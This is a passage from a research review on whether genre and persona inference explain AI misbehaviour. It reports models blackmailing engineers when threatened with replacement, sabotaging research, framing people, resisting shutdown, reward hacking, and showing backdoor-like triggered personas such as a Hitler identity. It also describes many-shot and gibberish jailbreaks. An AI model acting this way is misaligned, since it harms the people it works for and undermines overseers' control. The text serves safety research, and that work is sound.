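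The kind of text a problem appears in can affect how well a model solves it, but this doesn't show that the model inferred a genre. A fantasy quest can easily include a goal, obstacles and rules, whereas a gravestone has room for very little, so the unsuitable versions may have explained the problems badly. The genre label also seems to matter less than retelling the problem as a story. On the competition problems, eight open models solved 18.0% in the original wording, 26.9% as stories without genre or algorithm labels, and 27.4% with the labels.

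*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) examines the link between genre and character more directly by comparing the characters that models invent when prompted for stories in different genres. Science fiction and fantasy had the highest share of stylised and symbolic characters, while suspense stories and thrillers tended to have more natural ones. Models therefore expect different characters in different genres, as the two-level formula requires. But the prompts named the genre, so the models did not have to infer it.

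### Planted details that go unused

A model could recognise a thriller and still not follow its conventions. Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, studied a convention that many genres share, planting a detail and giving it a purpose later. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, a boot disappears from Sir Henry's hotel room, and the reader later learns that the villain stole it to teach his hound Sir Henry's scent. With the help of language models, they collected 629 pairs of planted details and payoffs from summaries of 148 books. The median gap between the two was 13 sentences.

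Six models each wrote the next sentence of summaries that had been cut off just before the payoff. A judge model scored the sentence 1 if it implied the author's payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With an ordinary prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, so a typical continuation ignored the planted detail. The scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.94 when the prompt listed the detail, the event that should trigger its payoff and the payoff itself, which is not surprising because the prompt then contained the answer.

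The low scores are some evidence against the claim that a planted secret compels a model to blackmail someone. This claim is one reading of the "Chekhov's gun" caveat in Anthropic's blackmail study, and it assumes that models have learned from fiction to use whatever a text conspicuously sets up. But the models often failed to use a planted detail where a human author had used it. If the convention were strong enough to produce blackmail in most runs, it should have had a clearer effect here.

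A defender can reply that a short prompt with one salient secret is different from a long story. A novel has many unresolved details, and a model can't know which one the author will return to next. In the blackmail scenario, the affair is almost the only thing that an AI facing replacement could use. Another experiment by Yun and colleagues gives this reply some support. They told models about a planted detail, then revealed the summary one sentence at a time and asked at each step whether the payoff was due. GPT-4.1-mini placed the payoff within three sentences of the right point 58% of the time. Of its mistimed answers, 235 were too early and 17 too late. Once a prompt draws attention to a detail, models may use it too readily.

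The reply is weaker than it appears, though, because Yun and colleagues used summaries, which already leave out most details irrelevant to the plot. The scoring is also strict. A model had only one sentence, and it could have used the detail in a way the author did not and still received a neutral score. The study is therefore moderate evidence against a general habit of using every planted detail, but weak evidence about a prompt built around a single secret. An experimenter could test the secret's effect directly by adding more and more unrelated loose ends to the blackmail emails and seeing whether the blackmail rate falls.

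### Stories replayed with and without the persona

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models continue 20 English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts from a point between 50% and 70% of the way through. The genres included science fiction, horror, romance and war. A model first used the earlier text to write a persona for each main character, covering traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then each played all the main characters. Other models managed the setting and minor characters but did not direct the plot.

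Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers ran that choice again with the persona removed. The model still had the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. A judge model placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross, where "cross" means using force, threats, coercion, theft or deception. The judge also read the persona without seeing the character's action, and decided which step, or which two neighbouring steps, fit the persona.

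The replays contained 3,846 of these decision points. Zhang and colleagues focused on the 2,824 that involved characters whose answers in interviews during the story still matched their personas. At about three-quarters of these points (72% to 81%, depending on the model), the model's default action, the one it took without the persona, was already within the range the persona accepted. The persona moved the action to a different step within its range at only 7% to 18% of points. The default action was too cautious for the persona at about one decision point in six and too forceful at about one in ten.

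For example, the character Isolde Varne places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and the model playing her confirmed this in every interview. But when her persona called for a forceful act, the model backed down, as it did when it played the same moment without her persona.

The table shows how often an action landed on exactly the step that the persona called for, across all six models.

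| Step the persona called for | Share of decision points | Matched with the persona | Matched without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model limits how far the character will go. Part of their evidence is that characters fell short of a call to cross a line 20% of the time, far more often than for any other step. But "cross" is the top of the scale, so any miss there must be a shortfall, just as any miss on "yield", the bottom, must be an overshoot. Characters followed calls to cross a line more often than calls to yield. With the persona in place, actions overshot the call at about 10% of all points and fell short at about 7%. The models' caution is therefore clearer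 in their defaults than in the characters they played.

The last column also shows that when a persona called for force, threats or deception, the model chose them about two-thirds of the time even without the persona. The situation and the story so far were apparently enough to produce these choices, as the genre-inference hypothesis would predict. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the model had written the preceding scenes with the persona in place, so some of the persona's influence remained in the text, which makes its effect look smaller than it is.

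The replayed stories as a whole were much tamer than the individual choices. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts and is engaged two years later, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

The replays moved away from their originals in the same direction, towards calmer events, cooler relationships and unsettled conflicts. This is evidence against a strong role for genre conventions, which should make a romance and a horror story develop differently. Some long conversations with deployed chatbots escalate instead. The set-up probably contributed to the pattern, because the characters acted in turn with no author steering them towards an ending, and a referee model stopped the replay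 when the story stalled. The study also can't show what a base model would have done, because removing the persona leaves a post-trained model with its usual defaults.

GPT-5.5 also played all 40 stories with no personas. At first it inferred who the characters were from the setting and earlier scenes, but its answers matched the characters less and less as the stories went on.

### Better at heroes than villains

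Post-training could explain some of this caution, because it rewards prosocial (helpful and considerate) behaviour. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can play characters who lack these qualities. They chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from heroes such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene to continue. A judge model deducted points for anything out of character.

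The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models portrayed ordinary selfishness almost as poorly as malice.

Among villains, the models lost the most points on those described as hypocritical or deceitful, and they often replaced scheming with open aggression. In a scene where a manipulative queen confronts a suspicious king, Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult him while he threatened to send her back "in pieces".

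Yi and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training. Rigby and colleagues argue that safety training itself derives from human writing, in which prosocial stories predominate, and that models prefer central, sympathetic roles because those roles predominate in their training text. The benchmark's source material gives this mixed support. Of the 54,591 character portrayals from which Yi and colleagues drew their test, only 2.6% were villains. But 27.5% were egoists and only 23.6% were paragons, and the models still played egoists much worse. Rarity therefore doesn't explain the pattern well, although this collection may not resemble the text the models learned from. Safety training seems the likelier cause, but neither paper compares a post-trained model with its base model, which would test this directly.

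These results make it less plausible that a thriller simply switches a model into a villain's role. If a few genre cues could do that, an explicit request to play a villain should work at least as well. But a performance that a judge rates as poor can still include a dangerous act. Blackmail is a fairly open threat, closer to the aggression that models readily write than to the subtle deceit they write badly.

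### Story against persona

Unlike these studies, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) directly compared the influence of story with that of persona. It used three text games that had the same structure but different stories. The player traces a disease outbreak on an island in one game, diagnoses an IT fault as a support engineer in another, and investigates a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion as a detective in the third. Each game has four stages, and in each stage the player can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between locations. Three models played the games under ten personas, such as a careful reader or someone who learns through conversation, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

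The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the outbreak, read most in the IT office and tested most in the mansion. But models that talked more in the outbreak, or tested more in the mansion, generally did worse.

Two further checks support the result. Before running a fourth game, set in a kitchen, Wang and colleagues predicted that it would produce more talking than the average of the other three, and it did (21% of actions against 18%). They also replaced the names of the actions with codes, so that "talk" became "ACTION_BETA". The share of talking in the outbreak game rose from 31% to 52%, which suggests that the model was responding to the story and not to an association with the word "talk". The renaming check used only seven sessions per game.

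The games hold the decision's structure fixed while changing the story, much as the missing blackmail experiment would, but their choices are harmless. The stories differ in subject as well as genre, so a model may talk more during an outbreak because it associates medicine with consultations, without having inferred what kind of document it is in. The personas were descriptions of learning styles, which are probably easier to override than a character with a grudge and a secret.

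Wang and colleagues found that the story had a strong effect, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that stories in many genres drifted towards the same standstill, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Developers have little reason to train a model to prefer reading over talking, so the story can determine that choice. They do train models to avoid threats and deception, so those defaults are harder for a story to override. Assigned personas changed fewer choices than their detailed descriptions might suggest. For five of the six models in the replays, the persona prevailed in 54% to 68% of the cases where it conflicted with the default.

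On this reading, genre most influences choices that post-training has left open. To explain blackmail, genre would have to overcome the model's usual caution. That might be possible if, as Kutasov and colleagues propose, Claude 4's safety training left a gap in situations where the model acts as an agent with tools. None of these fiction and role-play studies put a model in charge of a company's email, so they can't show whether that caution would have held there.

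## Training experiments: changing what the model expects of AI characters

Unlike a prompt, training changes what a model expects of every text, including how it expects an AI character to behave. If a model blackmails an engineer because pretraining taught it that fictional AIs do such things, then training it on new text about well-behaved AIs should make the blackmail rarer. Anthropic and others have tried this, and it works to a degree, but it is harder to show that it works by changing what the model expects of AI characters.

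### The persona selection model

Much of this research starts from the persona selection model, a theory that Anthropic researchers published in February 2026. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Some of these personas are possible versions of the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then provides evidence about which version is right. Each training episode pairs an input x with an output y, and the theory turns on what sort of character would answer x with y. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule again:

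p(persona | episode) ∝ p(persona) × p(y | x, persona)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Personas that would probably have given the answer gain weight, and the others lose it. Training still leaves a distribution over personas, which the context of each conversation narrows further. The researchers explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. A user fills the prompt with dialogues in which an assistant obeys harmful requests, and these dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys every request.

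The hidden variable in the theory is the speaker, but the researchers also consider a version in which the language model simulates a whole story around the Assistant. In a plot like that of the television series *Breaking Bad*, for example, the Assistant would be helpful at first and later become corrupt. The change would come from the plot, and nothing in the Assistant's character would foretell it. This is close to the genre-inference hypothesis, but the researchers offer it as one of several possibilities and don't test it.

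They don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they allow that some goals could belong to no persona. They also note that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools, that the Assistant may differ from one context to another, and that the model may portray it badly or stop portraying it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received an unfilled template placeholder as the user's entire message and replied with the rest of a computer program, apparently continuing a script in which such a placeholder would appear. This is a small but direct example of a model responding to the kind of document it seems to be in.

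The researchers also list evidence that seems to contradict their theory. Models make mistakes that few educated people would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied and then confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8 in the same reply. Automated searches can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, although nobody would infer an obliging character from them. The researchers attribute all three to the model portraying its character badly, as when an author lacks the skill to write a genius convincingly. That may be correct, but the theory is difficult to refute if it can explain contrary evidence this way.

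Another observation that counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text is that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes in the user's voice. The researchers began a user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, the coin landed on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning script 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

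### Insecure code, bird names and the Terminator

The theory's main support comes from experiments in which narrow training had surprisingly broad effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a small set of examples in which the assistant answered ordinary coding requests with insecure code and never mentioned the security holes. The resulting models also misbehaved outside programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training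 code was secure or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

Under the persona selection model, the training data is evidence about what kind of person is replying. Someone who hides vulnerabilities in code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on replies that do this gives those personas more weight, and they also shape the model's answers to questions about medicine and history.

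In a later paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889. They also trained a model to reply like the protective Terminator of the second film in the series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film.

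Another of their datasets contained 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. The trained model behaved like a normal assistant on ordinary prompts, but when a prompt asked for that format, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses.

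Of these results, only the bird names point to a property of a whole document. A page that uses such names was probably printed in the nineteenth century, and that date would explain the model's answer of 38 states just as well as its author's lifetime would. However, a period is not a genre, since a field guide and a novel can come from the same decade. The Terminator result is closest to the two-level formula, because the year indicates which film the scene belongs to and the film determines what the machine does. But the model could also simply associate the Terminator and 1984 with killing. The insecure-code and Hitler results concern only a character. The training replies were all chat answers, so the model had no reason to infer a different kind of document.

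### Inoculation prompting as explaining away

If a training episode is evidence about the speaker, changing the prompt should change what we can infer from the episode. Suppose a malicious programmer hides a security hole in half of his replies, and a well-meaning one leaves a hole by accident in 2% of hers. One reply with a hole then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 25. If the user has asked for a hole, both programmers will supply one almost every time, so the odds barely change and the reply is almost no evidence about character. This effect is known as explaining away.

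In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction requesting the unwanted trait before each fine-tuning example, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts contained "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time, but a model trained with the instruction before the Spanish examples reliably used French.

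For emergent misalignment, a single sentence during training telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour that three datasets otherwise caused. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how work is scored), and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A placebo instruction that resembled a description of insecure code, but didn't mention the errors, had no such effect.

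Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in the data and that the instruction explains it away. This is plausible for hidden security holes, but less so for a taste for recorder solos, which few readers would take as a sign of malice. A defender could say that people who profess such tastes online are often trying to provoke others, but that would need separate evidence.

They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve character. Training changes a model's weights more when an answer is surprising, so an instruction that already makes the answer likely reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. To test part of this, they first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked only weakly against capitals.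 So an instruction can draw on an association the model learned earlier, but not consistently.

A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues, measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it inoculated the model when used in training. The two measures had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Both explanations predict this, because an instruction that makes the behaviour likely from an ordinary assistant also makes it unsurprising. These experiments therefore can't show whether the model has revised its view of a character or merely had less to learn.

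### Cues that bring the persona back

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies for emergent misalignment leave it in place in certain contexts. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, or trained on helpful chats afterwards, and then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question once in its normal form and once with a cue from the training data. For insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

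| Fine-tuning data | Model | Normal questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
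| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

The topic of a prompt can also be a cue for misaligned answers. Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

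Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. A Bayesian reader would infer the same from mixed data. A single persona would fit the data badly, since a malicious speaker would not write thousands of helpful replies, but a speaker who is malicious only when writing code would fit all of it. The cue contains no request for bad behaviour, and the Python format is a feature of a kind of document. These experiments therefore show that a model can learn to associate a persona with a kind of text and adopt it when that kind of text appears. However, the researchers created this association themselves, so the experiments do not show whether pretraining creates a similar one between thrillers and villains.

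The sizes of the effects fit Bayes' rule less well. Three replies, each with an odds ratio of 25, would multiply the odds on malice by more than 15,000, and the training sets contain far more than three. A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would be almost certain that the coder was malicious, yet most answers were still acceptable even with the cue. On a question that offered the model one wish, adding more insecure code beyond a certain point made misaligned answers less common, although more evidence should have made them more common.

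Inoculation has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when the test prompt left the instruction out. With the instruction, they gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Its meaning should count as evidence against an odd persona, so similarity to the training prompt seems to matter more than meaning here.

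According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the best predictor of whether a prompt revives the behaviour is how closely the network's internal state resembles its state in the training context. Comparing the texts themselves predicts this less well. The finding is a correlation, based on two behaviours in one family of models.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness when training prompts tie misbehaviour to an invented token for quarantine. The misalignment score rose from 0.21 by default to 0.51 with a quarantine cue, 0.43 with a simulation cue and 0.38 with a sandbox cue. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it wrote that it was in a test. A hint that a situation isn't real can therefore raise or lower misbehaviour, probably depending on what the model learned to associate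 with such hints in training.

### Better stories about AI

The most direct way to test the influence of stories and other writing about AI is to change how much of it a model reads in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves when it speaks as an AI. It is weaker evidence for inference over genre, because a model could learn "AIs behave well" as a general fact and apply it in every kind of document.

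Kutasov and colleagues proposed that Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios because it fell back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, mostly from science fiction. To test this, they had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The researchers trained one base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and another on the transcripts alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often in the test scenarios.

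Kutasov and colleagues got a larger effect by combining stories with other documents about the constitution. With a large and carefully made set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories narrated an AI's thoughts and feelings as it handled ordinary difficult conversations, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. The researchers don't know which of these elements matters, and any stories about kind AIs might work.

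Later training could have erased these gains, so Kutasov and colleagues tested whether they survive reinforcement learning. They trained four versions of a smaller model on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions previously trained on constitution documents behaved better than the others from the start and throughout, and reinforcement learning improved them further. The four versions differed in constitution documents and chat data, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of stories alone.

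The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In the terms of the persona selection model, this suggests that the documents taught the models about a character called Claude but did not lead them to fully identify the speaker with that character.

### Advice without stories

Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour without using any stories. They wrote chat transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The AI in these transcripts has no goal to protect and no tools, and it faces no threat of shutdown.

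Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three scenarios, which tested blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 30 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled these tests, in which an AI declined a similar temptation, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI also explained its values in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. Training on the advice transcripts achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens.

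Most of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The content of the advice evidently mattered much more than the chat format.

The success of the stories in reducing blackmail is only weak evidence that science fiction caused it, because training on advice to users also reduced it. Nobody concludes from the advice result that the model blackmailed because it had seen too little advice about copyright disputes. Several kinds of good example can improve a model, whatever made it misbehave. The two remedies can't be compared token for token, because the story experiments started from a base model and reported a different baseline.

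The advice result fits the persona selection model better than it fits an explanation based on fiction. Thoughtful advice is evidence of a thoughtful adviser, who is unlikely to blackmail anyone. In the training on temptation scenarios, well-behaved replies reduced misbehaviour more when Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing before them. This also fits the persona selection model, because good conduct under pressure to behave badly is stronger evidence of good character. Inoculation relies on the reverse effect, in which an instruction to misbehave makes bad conduct weaker evidence of bad character.

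### Story Imprinting

The characters in the stories Anthropic used were AIs like the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studies training on stories whose characters are all human. In these stories, which are 500 to 1,000 words long, one person helps another with an everyday problem. In most of the training examples, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. The researchers then tested the models in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

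In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 6,000 stories. In most, a polite person received good advice. In the rest, the person seeking help suddenly insulted the helper, who stayed friendly but began giving subtly harmful advice. When 100 of the stories had this twist, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. The rate with a rude user was 0.3% without fine-tuning and 0.9% after training only on the harmless stories.

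A second experiment conveyed the trait through narration instead of dialogue. The helper in each story gave sound advice about spreadsheets, while narrative details such as fingers pausing over the keys hinted at enjoyment or reluctance. The researchers trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on these stories and then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
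|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper shows no attitude | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column tests generalisation, because no story mentioned puzzles. A model that only copied phrases could not easily turn a description of someone's hands into a stated preference, or extend that preference to Sudoku.

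The Assistant also picked up habits more often from characters who resembled it. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type began talking about bees and the other about crows, with the animals swapped in half of the datasets. In later conversations, the Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of cases and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was much smaller, at 30% versus 20%, when a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed the preference, so the model had learned both habits and associated each with a type of person.

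They then used this effect to study the Assistant. They wrote stories that were identical except for the university named on the helper's mug or sweatshirt. The Assistant adopted the habits of people from universities such as Yale and Stanford 49.6% of the time, and those of people from less prestigious universities 21.7% of the time. The Assistant could also pick up moral views. When the characters from prestigious universities argued for putting future generations first, it gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

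The researchers think these results complicate the persona selection model. A third-person story about two people doesn't provide direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a persona who mentions bees whenever someone says "don't". They suggest that the model learns which behaviour follows an internal state representing a helpful person hearing a certain remark, and that a chat that produces a similar enough state triggers the same behaviour.

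The traits moved from fiction into chat, which matters for genre inference. If a model learned separate characters for each genre, learning how helpers behave in stories would change only its stories. The transfer suggests that a model shares much of what it knows about a type of character across genres, which helps explain how stories about good AIs could improve an agent that reads company email. It also leaves genre a smaller role in the explanation, because the character's manner made a large difference even though the stories and the conversations were different kinds of text.

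The experiments also weaken the claim that models learn bad behaviour specifically from fictional AIs. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. The paper also cites earlier work by Grosse and colleagues, who traced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down to documents in its training data. One of the most influential was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

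The training sets were small, uniform collections of synthetic stories with little plot, so they don't show how training on many real novels affects a model. Simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chats. But when they trained a base model on a mixture closer to real pretraining text, the rival characters' habits transferred much more weakly.

### Rarer thrillers or better machines

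In the two-level mixture, stories about well-behaved AIs could reduce blackmail either by making the thriller reading less probable or by making the model expect better behavior from AI characters in thrillers. Kutasov and colleagues describe the second change, since they expected the stories to make the base model's personas better aligned on average. Clearly fictional stories also seem unlikely to teach a model that fewer of its prompts are fiction. Kutasov and colleagues' safety exercises with tool definitions are a better candidate for the first change, because they could teach a model that a prompt full of tools is still an assistant task.

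The fall in the blackmail rate could mean that training made the model consider a thriller less likely, or that it made the model expect less harm from machines in thrillers. If, as in the worked example in the theory section, machines in thrillers do harm 70% of the time and assistants almost never do, a 65% blackmail rate means that the model gives the thriller a probability of about 93%. Training could then reduce the rate to 19% by lowering that probability alone to about 27%, or by lowering the machines' rate of harm alone from 70% to about 20%.

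A third description is that the stories add a new genre, "drama about a decent AI", which the same cues can indicate as readily as the thriller. In the formula, this is equivalent to making the machines more decent within one broad genre of AI drama, unless some cue distinguishes the two kinds of story. Whether training has changed the genre or the role therefore depends partly on how the experimenter defines the genres.

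No published experiment appears to separate these explanations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that should mainly affect the role. A generator guided by a constitution writes short first-person reflections, and the researchers insert them into pretraining documents after a marker for the assistant, so the same character comments on ordinary text throughout pretraining. But training a persona this way doesn't by itself show how the model would behave once it had recognised a thriller.

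The inoculation results show why the difference matters. With the Hitler data, the persona became rare in ordinary use, but a cue close to the training prompt brought it back nearly every time. If stories about good AIs work the same way, a sufficiently dramatic prompt would restore the blackmail. An experimenter could check by adding cues to the scenario, or a heading that labels it a thriller, until the blackmail rate stops rising. If the added cues multiplied the odds of a thriller by 100, then with the numbers above the rate would rise from 19% to about 68% if training had only made thrillers less probable, but would stay near 20% if training had made the machines in thrillers behave better.

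## Evidence from inside the network, and simpler mechanisms

Blackmail rates alone can't show whether training on stories made thrillers less probable or made the AI characters in them behave better. Measuring the network's activations might, because if a model keeps an estimate of genre or persona, some trace of it should appear there. Researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to personas, and have recovered close approximations of Bayesian posteriors from networks reading artificial sequences, but there is less evidence on genre.

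### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure for finding one is automatic and needs only a written description of the trait.

Besides steering with the vector, researchers can measure how far the activations extend in its direction without changing them. This measurement, called the projection, can be used to gauge the trait. Lu and colleagues note that Chen's team used persona vectors to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning.

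A projection would be a convenient measure to track while a model reads a thriller, but it isn't a probability. A model that assigned equal probability to a hostile speaker and a friendly one could have the same projection as a model that assigned nearly all its probability to a mildly unfriendly speaker.

Steering a model's persona is also less reliable than detecting it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), directions for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, detected personality well and reliably changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They had little effect on open-ended writing or when the prompt contained other context. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that steering vectors can also work unevenly across prompts. The belief dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering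 shifts a persona's prior, relied on yes-or-no answers, where steering works best.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role they generated 1,200 responses by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, then used a judge model to discard those that didn't express the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get the role's vector.

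They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the far end of the consultants' side. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. This axis points in broadly the same direction as the main direction of variation.

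The axis seems to predate post-training. Gemma's base model had almost the same main directions as the post-trained model when it processed the role responses. Pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. This supports the idea that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining text.

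Moving the activations along the axis also changes the persona. When a prompt cast Qwen as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With some steering away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it talked about praying to a god of code. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

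Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the persona in place. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, that told the model to play a character willing to help with harm. These succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts. Activation capping stops the projection on the axis from falling below a floor τ:

new activation = h − v × min(projection − τ, 0)

Here h is the original activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, h stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

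This is good causal evidence that a representation of persona affects which persona a model voices. But the jailbreaks explicitly assigned a role, so a model could follow the instruction without inferring a genre.

The same study also found shifts that nobody requested. Another AI model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The genre-inference hypothesis can easily accommodate this, since a therapy session is a different kind of document from a coding session.

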